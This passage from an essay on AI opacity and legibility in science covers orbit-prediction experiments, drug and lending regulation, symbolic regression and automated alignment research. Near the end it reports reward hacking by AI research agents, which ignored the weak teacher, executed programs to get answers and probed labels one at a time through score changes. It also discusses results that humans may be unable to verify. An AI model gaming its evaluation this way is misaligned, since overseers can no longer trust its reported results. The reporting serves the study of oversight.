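The harm from opacity is harder to measure, because an opaque predictor may do well on every case people think to test. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked for a hidden failure in predictions of planetary motion, where they already knew the right answer. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation that also applied to many other problems. The team asked whether a network trained to predict positions, as Kepler had done, would also arrive at Newton's law.

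Researchers used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million sequences of planets orbiting a sun, then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict each planet's next position. On solar systems it had never seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position (R² above 0.9999).

The team then tested how the network handled new problems. Under Newton's laws, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies determine what happens next. If the network had organised what it learned around these quantities, it should have needed only a few examples to learn another quantity that depends on them. The researchers made 100 small datasets of such dependent quantities and trained a separate copy of the network on each. The copies often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits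 in very similar states.

Next they tested the network on gravitational force. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points along the orbits of our own solar system, and it predicted the force at the other points poorly. They also trained it on the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems, then used an equation-finding program to look for a formula that matched its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, and all five were wrong. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance.

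The team also tried a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities and predicted each force from the two most similar known cases. The equation-finding program recovered Newton's law from this method's predictions in all five samples, so the test was possible to pass. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network behaved as if it had learned rules of thumb for predicting positions rather than a single law.

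They also gave a small version of the force problem to three language models from 2025, and the models mostly did badly. But the prompt left out the fact that the numbers were forces, and much stronger models have since appeared.

Experiments with the board game Othello showed more clearly how this hurts performance. The team trained five types of network to predict moves from game records, then gave them new tasks that depended on the state of the board, such as judging which colour had more pieces. Networks that generalised in line with the true board tended to learn these tasks better, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.96 depending on the task. Five types of network is a small sample, though, and even an imperfect grasp of the board was useful. Training on game records raised the transformer's accuracy at judging which colour had more pieces from 75% to 96%.

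These experiments test what a network has learned, not whether people can read it. Opacity matters because it hid the failure. A physicist would immediately reject a formula for gravity that left out distance, but the network's near-perfect position scores did not reveal the problem. The protein models that Masters and colleagues tested had a similar weakness despite their good scores.

*AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (Channing and Ghosh, 2025) gives the example of a model that accurately predicts a drug's toxicity without identifying the biochemical cause. Such a model may not help researchers design a safer drug or explain an unexpected failure.

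### Objections to the orbit experiment

In the main reply to Vafa's team, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argued that the way positions were encoded had made the law of gravity hard for the network to learn. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given the network each bin as a separate symbol, so it started training with no information about which bins were next to each other. Liu's team found that the trained network had only partly learned this. Their best simple estimate of a planet's position from the network's internal values had an R² of 0.86. A network without an accurate map of space can't calculate distances properly, so it can't calculate gravity.

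Liu's team gave new networks ordinary numerical coordinates and added noise during training so that the networks learned to recover from small errors. Even then, Newton's law did not appear until the team limited how many past positions the networks could use. With short time steps, Newton's laws determine a planet's next position from its last two, so a network given only those two almost has to calculate something like a force. If it is given 100, it can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

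| Past positions the network can use | How well its internal values encode force (R²) | How well they encode the ellipse (R²) | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 | Higher |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 | Lower |

These results weaken the case that such networks cannot learn physical laws. They also show that a network that has not learned Newton's law may still contain a compact model that people would recognise, such as Kepler's ellipses, which are as explicit as Newton's forces.

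The last column is the most worrying for the question of competition. The network that used ellipses predicted orbits more accurately than the one that used forces, so a laboratory that chose by accuracy would have discarded the network containing Newton's law. Liu and colleagues suspect that the Newtonian network would do better in situations unlike its training data, but they did not test this.

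Liu's team looked for force in the network's internal values, while Vafa's team tested whether the network could use force on a new task. Vafa and colleagues had avoided the internal approach because researchers might read a quantity from a network that doesn't use it. However, *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) warns in its subtitle that "invasive adaptation corrupts latent physics". Retraining a network on a new task changes its weights, so a later failure may be partly due to the retraining.

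Larger models of physical systems also have trouble with unfamiliar conditions. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) reports tests of five network designs on eight kinds of physical behaviour under 25 sets of conditions. More complex training data and larger models helped in some cases but did not reliably make the networks robust outside their training conditions. Whatever the orbit experiment's faults, these tests on less artificial problems support its warning about transfer.

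### Teaching people what a machine has found

Opacity would do less harm if people could usually find an explanation later, as they did for aspirin. The most direct test of this also used chess. In 2023 Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself, and teach them to grandmasters.

The researchers compared the lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with weaker alternatives and looked for patterns in the network's internal values that separated the two, treating each pattern as a possible concept. To find concepts that were new to people, they kept those that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. They then dropped any concept that they could not teach to a weaker version of AlphaZero using example positions, reasoning that a concept no other program could learn was unlikely to help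 a person.

Four grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's choices in those positions, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the final set than on the first, although their gains varied considerably.

Four players are too few for a reliable estimate of the gain, and some of the improvement may have come from practice with this kind of puzzle. The study also didn't test whether the players won more games afterwards. But grandmasters know more about chess than almost anyone, and these four still seem to have learned something from a network that nobody could fully explain. They learned it from examples, without a verbal account of the concept, so they may find it hard to pass on to a colleague.

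Physicists have gone further and turned machine-made designs into general principles. In the mid-2010s Mario Krenn and colleagues in Vienna wrote a program called Melvin, which combined standard optical components at random to find experiments that would produce particular quantum states of light. The team did not at first understand why one of Melvin's designs worked. By studying it, they found a general method of entangling photons that relies on making it impossible to tell which source the photons came from. They published the method in 2017, and physicists have since used it in new experiments.

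In 2025 Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari published computer-generated designs for gravitational-wave detectors, which measure tiny distortions of space. One strange-looking design added a large extra ring for the light to travel around. The physicists needed months to understand it, and connected it to theoretical work on reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had done decades earlier.

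These explanations were relatively easy to recover because the output was a diagram of familiar parts whose behaviour physicists can calculate. A researcher can remove a mirror from the simulation and see what changes. Although the method was opaque, physicists could read most of the result and lacked only the reason it worked. Explaining a single design can still take much longer than the 20 days in the worked example, as it did in the gravitational-wave case. The physicists could take that long because nobody was racing to publish a rival explanation.

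### Reading knowledge out of trained networks

Biologists have the harder task of finding explanations inside the network. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates the first network's internal values into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers then take the inputs that activate a feature and look for what they have in common.

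Elana Simon and James Zou of Stanford University applied this method to ESM-2, a network trained on protein sequences. They found many features that matched known biological categories, such as binding sites and structural patterns. Some features also appeared on proteins that databases had not labelled with the matching category, which suggested that the databases were incomplete. This is new information about particular proteins, but it fits categories biologists already had.

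Neuroscientists are trying the same approach. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes researchers who fitted a sparse autoencoder to a transformer trained on recordings of brain activity, and remarks that "we now need scientific models of our scientific models." The essay argues that a good theory compresses many observations into something small enough for a person to reason with. A list of thousands of features is easier to read than raw weights, but it is still far from being such a theory.

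An idea that nobody has had before is also difficult to recognise. Liu and colleagues could find force in their networks because they knew to look for it, and they acknowledge that their method requires this. Even with a familiar subject, researchers can look for the wrong thing. In earlier work on Othello, the results depended on whether researchers looked for "black" and "white" pieces or for pieces belonging to the player whose turn it was. Both describe the same board, but one was much easier to find in the network.

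People can make the search easier by building what they already know into the network. Vafa and colleagues mention work by Lemos and colleagues, who recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a network trained on orbital data after building his laws of motion into its design. This is a good strategy in mature sciences, but it helps less in fields such as neuroscience, where researchers don't yet know which laws to build in.

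### From small experiments to frontier research

Kirchner and colleagues needed problems with known answers to train both the prover and the verifier, but in frontier research the answers are not yet known. They suggest that a model might learn to write clearly on solved problems and continue to do so on unsolved ones, but they trained on a single set of school problems and did not test this. Mathematics may be the easiest field in which to test it, because a proof assistant can check whether an argument is correct even when nobody knows the answer. Biologists have no comparable way to check a new theory of ageing.

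Vafa and colleagues face the same difficulty because their test requires researchers to specify the true model in advance. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa suggests that success in cases where people know the underlying reality would make them more confident in cases where they don't. That is reasonable, but the orbit network also scored well on position in known cases.

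A widening gap between AI systems and their readers may also cause trouble. When Kirchner's team used a verifier with only a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. The team suspected that a verifier can be too weak for the method to work, but could not rule out poor settings as the cause. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. If people are the weak verifiers, a method that works with today's models may fail with much stronger ones. No one knows where human experts would fall on this scale, and the answer probably varies by subject.

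Explanations in words may also be the wrong goal for some discoveries. Kirchner and colleagues note that people easily recognise a face but struggle to explain how. The grandmasters' experience suggests that people can sometimes learn from examples instead. But learning this way takes time, and AI systems could produce new concepts faster than anyone could study them.

None of these experiments included a deadline or a rival. They give some idea of how much accuracy people would have to give up for legibility, and the work on separate translators suggests that it could eventually be very little. They provide much less evidence about delay, which caused most of the harm in the worked example. To estimate the effect of delay, researchers would need to record how long experts take to understand real machine-made results and how soon a competitor produces the next one.

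## Medicine, lending and physics, 2024 to 2026

Structural biologists and weather forecasters could stop asking for explanations because no rule required them. Drug companies and lenders have less freedom to do so because they answer to regulators. Physicists have no regulator, but they usually set out to find an explicit law, so a prediction without one falls well short of their goal.

### What drug regulators ask of an AI model

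Regulators have long approved drugs based on trial results, even when the drugs' mechanisms were unknown. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took a similar approach to AI in a January 2025 draft, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*. The draft covers models that produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The FDA defines a model's credibility as trust in its performance for a particular use, based on evidence the company must provide.

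The draft sets out seven steps. The company states the question it wants to answer, defines the model's exact role, and assesses the risk of relying on the model. It then plans how to show that the model is credible, carries out the plan, documents the results, and decides whether the model is adequate for that role.

Risk depends on how much the decision rests on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be. In one of the FDA's examples, a drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, and a model alone decides which trial participants can go home after a dose. Both factors are high, so the risk is high. In the other, a model checks images of vials for the right amount of an injectable drug. A mistake could still be serious, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch, so the FDA rates the risk as medium.

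For a high-risk model, the FDA may ask for the architecture, the input features, the parameters, the training data and the results of tests on independent data. A company could provide all of this without being able to explain why the model sent a particular participant home. If the evidence falls short, the company can add other kinds of evidence, test more rigorously, add controls, change the modelling approach, or revise or drop the proposed use. The FDA's list of remedies does not include explaining individual outputs.

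The draft also leaves out drug discovery, so a company can use an opaque predictor to find a molecule without following any of the seven steps. The molecule then goes through the usual trials. In Duede's terms, the model is used for discovery and the trials for justification.

European regulators give explanation slightly more weight. According to GaBI Online's *European position paper on AI in medicinal product lifecycle*, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) may accept black-box models in some low-risk circumstances if transparent ones perform worse. So the EMA prefers transparent models but does not always require them. In January 2026 the EMA and the FDA agreed on ten *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development*. Under these principles, developers should "consider" interpretability and explainability when they design a model, but should support its use with tests of its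 predictive performance.

None of these texts binds companies as a statute does, and the FDA's plans have become harder to predict. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that the agency's commissioner, chief AI officer and acting chief information officer all left. The acting commissioner says AI is still a top priority. The FDA uses a language model, Elsa, to help staff write and summarise reports, and the number of AI uses it reported rose by 148% between 2024 and 2025.

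### Explanations on the production line

European regulators have proposed requiring explanations for AI models used in drug manufacturing. In July 2025 they drafted *Annex 22*, an addition to the rules on good manufacturing practice, with PIC/S, an international body of medicines inspectors. It covers models in "critical" uses, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

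When a manufacturer tests such a model, its system should record which features of the data contributed to each decision, and someone must review those features before approving the test results. Suppose a camera system learns to reject cracked vials, but a heat map shows it is responding to a reflection that happened to be in most photographs of cracked ones. The system might pass the test and then fail when the factory changes its lighting. The regulators want an explanation, in addition to a test of accuracy, to guard against error.

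The draft says generative AI, including large language models, should not be used in critical applications. It also excludes models that keep learning during use and models that can give different outputs for the same input. Drapeau (2026) reports in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that the industry pushed back. The EMA responded with a two-day workshop in June and July 2026 on how manufacturers might control the risks. Drapeau takes this as a sign that the ban may soften, though the EMA has not said so. In August the text was still a draft, and the EMA's inspectors planned to send a final version to the European Commission in the last quarter of the year.

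Drapeau also doubts that the demand for explanation would work for a language model. If a manufacturer asks one why it gave an answer, the model produces more text, which may sound plausible without describing how the model computed the answer. An inspector might be worse off with that explanation than with none, because it creates unjustified confidence.

Drapeau would instead rely on a qualified person to make the final decision. A manufacturer would have to show that this person can catch known kinds of mistake, such as a fabricated reference, when using a particular version of a system for a particular task. The FDA already enforced a simpler form of this responsibility in April 2026, when it sent a warning letter to a manufacturer that had used AI-generated specifications and production records without adequate review by its quality unit.

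If the ban softens this way, manufacturers could use models that nobody can explain, as long as someone is accountable for the results. But a reviewer sees only the finished output, and people tend to trust automated systems too readily. The regulators would also need to know how well people did the job before. *Annex 22* requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, but Drapeau thinks most organisations have never measured their human staff's error rate.

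### The plausible mechanism route

For some rare diseases, knowing the mechanism can save a company time. In February 2026 the FDA published draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework*, for treatments tailored to a specific genetic fault. It mainly discusses genome editing and therapies based on RNA, the molecule that carries genetic instructions within a cell. Akin Gump's *HHS Kicks Off Rare Disease Week with FDA Release of Draft Guidance* (2026) explains that randomised trials are impractical because so few people have these conditions.

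A company has to meet five conditions:

- It has identified the specific abnormality that causes the disease.
- The treatment acts on that abnormality.
- Doctors know how the disease progresses without treatment.
- Tests confirm that the treatment reached or edited its target.
- Patients improve.

The draft keeps the legal standard of at least one adequate and well-controlled study plus confirmatory evidence. But according to Ropes & Gray's *Rare Disease in Focus at FDA New Draft Guidance* (2026), the FDA expects the first study in humans to be the main evidence for approval. A company normally runs several trials before the decisive one. Researchers can also compare patients' condition after treatment with their condition before it, if the usual course of the disease is known well enough.

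The usual course matters because it determines how likely patients are to improve without treatment. Suppose three patients receive a treatment and all three improve. If only 1% of untreated patients would improve over the same period, the chance of all three improving when the treatment does nothing is 0.01³, or one in a million. If 30% would improve anyway, the chance is 0.3³, or about 2.7%. These figures assume that the three are typical patients and that doctors measure improvement fairly, which is hard to guarantee when everyone knows who received the treatment.

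Evidence about the mechanism also supports the case for a treatment, because showing that an edit corrected the faulty gene makes it more likely that the edit caused the improvement. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a Plausible Mechanism Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) notes that the FDA may accept data on the mechanism as confirmatory evidence. In June the agency published revised draft guidance that would extend this beyond individualised treatments. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), the draft would let one main trial be enough in more circumstances, and information about the mechanism is one of several things that could replace a second trial.

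Here the legibility tax can be negative, because a company that understands how its treatment works may reach patients sooner than one that doesn't. But the company has to understand the disease and the treatment, not any AI system that helped design the treatment. It could use an opaque predictor to choose an edit and still qualify if it could show what the edit did in the patient.

It isn't clear how often companies will get this advantage. Ropes & Gray note that within the past year the FDA had rejected several treatments for rare diseases that relied on similar evidence, and asked for conventional randomised trials instead. Tracy Beth Høeg, then acting head of the FDA's drug centre, said the framework could apply even to common diseases, but few common diseases seem to make a randomised trial impractical. Many rare diseases don't qualify either, because nobody has studied their usual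 course well enough. Friends of Cancer Research's *US FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework May Exclude Patients It Aims to Help* adds that patient groups want the FDA to accept treatments that slow a disease, as well as those with dramatic effects. A slower decline is much harder to distinguish from normal variation between patients, even when the mechanism is clear.

### Reasons for a refused loan

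In lending, the explanation is for the person the decision affects. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require US lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons or tell them how to get those reasons. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the regulation, told lenders that these requirements apply no matter how complex their model is.

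Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. The lender may list "length of residence" as a reason, for example, without saying more. It must include a principal reason even if the applicant wouldn't understand how that reason relates to creditworthiness. So an applicant can find out what to check or dispute without learning why the factor predicts default.

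With a simple scorecard, a lender can see how many points the applicant lost on each item. With a complex model, a common method is to calculate Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games and divide the difference between two scores among the features responsible. Suppose a typical applicant scores 700 and a lender requires 650. One applicant has unusually high debt and a short credit history, and the model gives these scores:

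| Debt | Credit history | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | Typical | 700 |
| High | Typical | 680 |
| Typical | Short | 690 |
| High | Short | 600 |

If the lender changes the debt first, the score falls by 20 points. If the lender changes the history first, changing the debt then lowers the score by 90. The Shapley value for debt is the average of these, 55 points. The same calculation gives 45 points for the short history, and the two values add up to the whole gap of 100.

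The lender would therefore list debt first and credit history second. Both reasons are true of the model, but the list doesn't show how they combine, so the applicant can't learn from it that fixing either problem alone would have been enough to get the loan.

The order of the reasons can also depend on the comparison group. The commentary on Regulation B lets a lender compare an applicant's scores with the averages for all applicants or for those who only just passed, so two honest lenders with the same scorecard could give different main reasons. Suppose an applicant gets 30 points for debt and 20 for credit history. If the averages for all applicants are 60 and 40, the larger shortfall is in debt, at 30 points against 20. If the averages for those who just passed are 45 and 38, the larger shortfall is in credit history, at 18 points against 15.

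Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, warn more generally that explanations added after the fact can create a false sense of understanding. They want researchers to test whether an explanation is stable and reflects what influences the model. A refused applicant can't run such tests, because only the lender has the model. The problem is probably manageable for models that score a fixed list of financial facts, since a lender can change one fact and recalculate the score. It would be much worse if lenders started asking language models for both the decision and the reasons.

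American regulators have loosened other parts of lending law without removing the duty to give reasons. The Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, but that duty comes from the Act and the regulation. In November 2025 it proposed changes to Regulation B, mainly so that a lending practice would no longer count as discriminatory just because it has unequal effects on different groups, but it did not propose changing the duty to give reasons. Comparing refusal rates between groups can reveal errors in an opaque model without anyone seeing how the model works. If lenders do less of it, more of those errors will have to be found through the reasons given to individuals.

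### The European right to an explanation

European law already gave some people a right to an explanation before the European Union (EU) passed its AI Act in 2024. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that, under data protection law, a person in that position can demand to know which personal data the check used and how. The explanation has to be intelligible, so handing over a complicated formula isn't enough.

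Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to request an explanation, even when a human makes the final decision. It covers decisions that significantly affect the person and rely on certain "high-risk" systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right was due to apply from 2 August 2026, along with most of the duties on high-risk systems.

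In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to delay those duties. It argued that the technical standards companies needed were late, and that enforcing the duties without them would raise costs. The proposal was part of a package to simplify digital rules, which the Commission presented as a way to make European companies more competitive. Civil rights groups objected that the proposal weakened protections before anyone had tried them. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed that the duties would apply to uses such as lending from 2 December 2027.

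The Commission's proposal delayed the chapter that defines high-risk systems and sets out the duties of the companies that build and use them. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so a lender could argue that it has no practical effect until the definition takes effect.

Concerns about competition therefore delayed most of the new requirements but abolished none. The missing standards were a stronger reason for delay than competition within Europe, because under the Act foreign companies that offer their systems in the EU face the same rules there as European ones. European developers could still lose ground abroad if compliance costs leave them less to spend on their models.

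### How symbolic regression finds an equation

Physicists value an equation such as Newton's law of gravitation partly because it applies to situations nobody had measured when it was found. Symbolic regression searches for such equations automatically. The computer looks for both the form of the equation and the best numbers to put in it, whereas in ordinary regression a researcher chooses the form and the computer finds only the numbers.

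Vinuesa and colleagues describe two main methods. In genetic programming, a program builds formulas from simple pieces such as addition and sines, then combines and alters the best ones over many rounds. In sparse regression, the researcher supplies a library of possible terms, and the program looks for the smallest set that fits the data. Both methods reward simplicity as well as accuracy, because a complicated enough formula can fit almost any data.

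Suppose someone drops a ball from a tall building and finds that it has fallen 4.9, 19.4, 43.1 and 75.2 metres after one, two, three and four seconds. A program might compare these formulas for the distance d after t seconds:

| Formula | Fitted numbers | Largest error (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| d = 15.8t | 1 | 12.2 |
| d = 4.73t² | 1 | 0.55 |
| d = 4.9t² − 0.0125t⁴ | 2 | About 0.01 |
| A cubic curve through all four points | 4 | 0 |

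The cubic curve fits the data exactly, but it has the ball already 0.4 metres down when it is released. To avoid such formulas, the program can add a penalty to a formula's error for each fitted number. With a penalty of 1 metre, the second formula has the lowest total, at 1.55 metres, compared with about 2.0 for the third and 4 for the cubic. With a penalty of 0.1 metres, the third formula has the lowest total. The researcher sets the penalty and so decides how much accuracy to give up for simplicity. In this example, the third formula replaces the second once the penalty falls below about half a metre.

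The simpler formula leaves out air resistance, but the same form works in other places. On the Moon, which has no air, a falling object follows d = 0.81t². A physicist who had accepted only the most accurate formula would have had more trouble seeing that the two cases obey the same law.

Vinuesa and colleagues make the same argument with Galileo. His constant gravity described objects falling through air less accurately than a rule that accounted for their density, but later physicists could add air resistance to it. Their other example, that Kepler's ellipses were less accurate than Ptolemy's ancient system of circles, is wrong. Kepler's predictions were much better, so he gave up no accuracy to make his theory easier to understand.

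Researchers have used these methods on real problems. *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) mentions a formula that uses the distribution of nearby mass to predict how concentrated dark matter is. Vinuesa and colleagues list new models of turbulence and plasmas (gases of charged particles). These formulas summarise particular kinds of data, and none is as general as Newton's laws.

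### The argument over explanation in physics

Shalyt and colleagues at the Technion in Israel and MIT worry that AI is taking physics backwards. Human physics advanced from ancient eclipse cycles, which predicted eclipses without explaining them, to Kepler's equations and then Newton's principles. AI's best-known contributions have gone in the other direction, from programs that searched for equations to networks such as AlphaFold and GraphCast that predict without equations.

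They blame incentives more than any limit on what AI can do. Developers have learned that large models with plenty of data often beat models built around human theories, so they optimise for prediction. But the great advances in physics have often started where data were scarce or misunderstood. Einstein began with principles about how the laws of physics should look to different observers, not with measurements of Mercury's orbit. He found a theory that satisfied those principles, general relativity, and then looked for ways to test it.

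An opaque predictor also makes it harder to learn from failure. When an experiment contradicts an explicit theory, physicists can ask which assumption was wrong, but developers who retrain a network after a bad prediction have no mistaken idea to identify from the error. Shalyt and colleagues add that building known laws into a network lets it learn from less data and work better under new conditions, so explicit structure can improve prediction as well as understanding.

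Their history is selective, as they partly admit. Their examples of recent AI work include language models that found formulas for how particles scatter, a return to explicit equations. Weather and protein folding are also poor tests of whether AI can find new fundamental laws, because forecasters already knew the equations of the atmosphere, and biologists wanted the shapes of particular proteins. The better evidence for their concern is that they could find no case where AI had successfully introduced a new physical principle or mathematical framework.

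Shalyt and colleagues also give the best argument against insisting on explanations. Some discoveries may depend on new mathematics that AI systems can share with one another but can't explain to people, in which case "attempts at human understanding might just slow down progress". They point out that cooperating AI agents sometimes drift away from ordinary language, and that some language models can now reason in strings of numbers instead of words. Neither has yet led to a physical theory that humans can't understand, so the possibility is still speculative. People might not recognise such a discovery, so Shalyt and colleagues suggest looking for signs such as how much the system had compressed its data.

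Some subjects may also have no simple laws to find. Physicists can often ignore small-scale details when they describe something large, as engineers ignore individual atoms when they calculate how water flows through a pipe. In many materials and living cells, those details can't be ignored, and an accurate but opaque predictor may be the best anyone can get. Nobody can tell in advance which subjects are like this, so a laboratory that stops looking for a law might be sensibly accepting that none exists or might be giving up too early.

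Shalyt and colleagues propose testing whether AI systems can discover the hidden laws of artificial worlds, or general relativity when trained only on what physicists knew before it. If the systems passed such tests but kept failing in the real world, the remaining laws might be too complicated or too hard to test. Until someone does this convincingly, Shalyt and colleagues want explanatory systems developed alongside predictive ones. They do not propose that physicists reject unexplained predictions.

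### Who pays when the account is missing

In lending, a poorly explained refusal mostly harms the applicant. Someone who never learns that a credit file contains an error can't correct it and may be refused again elsewhere. The lender loses one customer, who may not have been profitable, and saves the expense of producing good reasons. Competition therefore gives lenders little incentive to explain refusals, so the duty to explain them depends on regulators and courts. In the United States, that duty has lasted since the 1970s because it applies to every lender and because a short list of reasons is cheap to produce.

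In medicine, patients are at risk if an AI model fails in a way that its tests didn't reveal, and a company that doesn't know how its drug works may need a larger or additional trial. So companies competing to reach the market first have a reason to look for the mechanism, at least where the FDA will accept it as evidence. They have less reason to explain their AI models, because the FDA and the EMA mostly want to know how well a model performs.

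In physics, someone who uses an opaque predictor may see no harm for years. The harm falls on later researchers, who have no theory to extend and fewer clues about which experiment to try next. They have no regulator to complain to, and they may never know what they missed. A laboratory under pressure to publish may compare models only on the data it already has and discard a law that would have worked elsewhere. Such a comparison would have ruled out the orbit network that had learned Newton's forces.

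## AI research itself, 2025 and 2026

In the knot-theory case, an opaque network helped mathematicians find a readable conjecture. AI developers, by contrast, have generally understood their research but not the models it produces. As AI systems do more of that research, developers could stop understanding it too. The leading companies are competing closely, and an error in work that nobody has read could end up in a model with millions of users, or in the methods meant to keep such a model under control.

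### How much people still do

AI generates 75% of Google's new code, up from 25% in October 2024, and human developers review it, according to The Decoder's *75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The two figures are compatible because a developer can direct a change without typing any of it. Neither figure measures how well anyone understood the code. A developer who asks for a faster program and sees it pass its tests has steered the change, even if they never read the code.

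Writing code faster also makes review a larger share of the total time. Google's developers and AI agents completed one complex code migration six times faster than a year earlier. Suppose a change used to take six hours to write and one hour to review. Skipping the review would have saved one hour in seven. If writing becomes six times faster and reviewing doesn't, skipping the review saves one hour in two, which doubles the developer's output. AI can speed up the review as well, but then the developer is relying on one model's assessment of another model's work.

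In October, Google found no significant speed-up in its AI progress. On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The lab had just released four models in five weeks. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs on its own, and that he said humans would keep overseeing it. Google's finding and Kavukcuoglu's statement could both be right if AI helps the lab release models more often without making each one much better than the earlier trend predicted.

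### Experiments in automated alignment research

Some researchers have tried handing whole projects to AI. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the open alignment problem of how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The weak model stands in for people who will have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

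The researchers scored each method by the share of the performance gap it closed, (s − w)/(c − w), where w is the weak teacher's accuracy, s is the strong student's accuracy after learning from that teacher, and c is the student's accuracy after learning from correct answers. If the teacher gets 60% right and the student could reach 80%, a method that brings the student to 70% scores 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods for judging which of two chatbot replies people prefer, and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. Each agent started with a different vague suggestion, because without these, they quickly settled on similar ideas.

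Wen and colleagues chose a problem with a single clear score, which most alignment problems lack. The agents' methods also transferred unevenly. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best one scored 0.94 on mathematics tasks and 0.47 on coding tasks. The second best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model, it produced no statistically significant improvement.

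The agents also gamed the score in ways none of the researchers had predicted. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. On the coding tasks, where the student had to judge whether programs were right, agents ran the programs to get the answers. Agents also found correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. Limiting the number of attempts helped only when the limit was extremely strict.

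The researchers caught and disqualified entries that had cheated. The score was the project's outside check, but an agent that cheated could still get a high score, so someone had to know how the agent had earned it. A research agent can look for weaknesses in the test, whereas a weather model can't influence tomorrow's weather to improve its score. Anthropic concludes that humans need to inspect both the results and the methods of automated researchers.

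In a later study, Anthropic had Claude look for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in other models, such as deception and flattery. Its methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. For deception, the average was 85%, compared with 20% for proposals from six experienced safety researchers. The comparison was unequal, though, because the researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their proposals after seeing the results.

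Anthropic also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In 60 hours it found a method that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its usual alignment training. The method used just over 2,000 training examples from simple templates or public datasets. A person could read them all in about a working week, at a minute each, but reading them would not show what the training had changed inside the model. Anthropic had to rely on benchmarks to judge that, and acknowledges that the methods it accepted may have damaged abilities it did not measure.

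### Research that people may be unable to check

The agents' ideas have been easy enough to follow so far. In the second study, 98% of the methods for reducing flattery used the same published technique. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have needed to devise them. They had worried that the agents would keep adding tricks to raise the score. The methods did grow more complex at first, but then levelled off in complexity while the scores kept rising. Even one of the strangest methods is simple to describe. It mainly kept the training examples on which the weak teacher's judgement best fitted the strong model's own way of grouping similar texts.

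Wen and colleagues don't expect this to last if developers reward agents only for results. They predict that agents would then produce ideas that are hard to verify, at which point "science is no longer about understanding but merely hill-climbing". Anthropic calls this possibility "alien science" and suggests that checking results could become the main bottleneck in alignment research, ahead of finding good ideas.

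Wen and colleagues propose training the agents to be legible. Two of these researchers, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jan Leike, had already studied how such training might reduce performance. Kirchner's earlier experiment found a loss of 20 percentage points in accuracy on school mathematics. A company that accepted a similar loss in its research would give an advantage to any rival that trained its agents only for high scores. Using a separate model to rewrite the findings might avoid most of the loss, as it did for Kim and Lee, but that model could also write a convincing argument for a result that an agent had obtained by cheating.

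### Whether written reasoning stays readable

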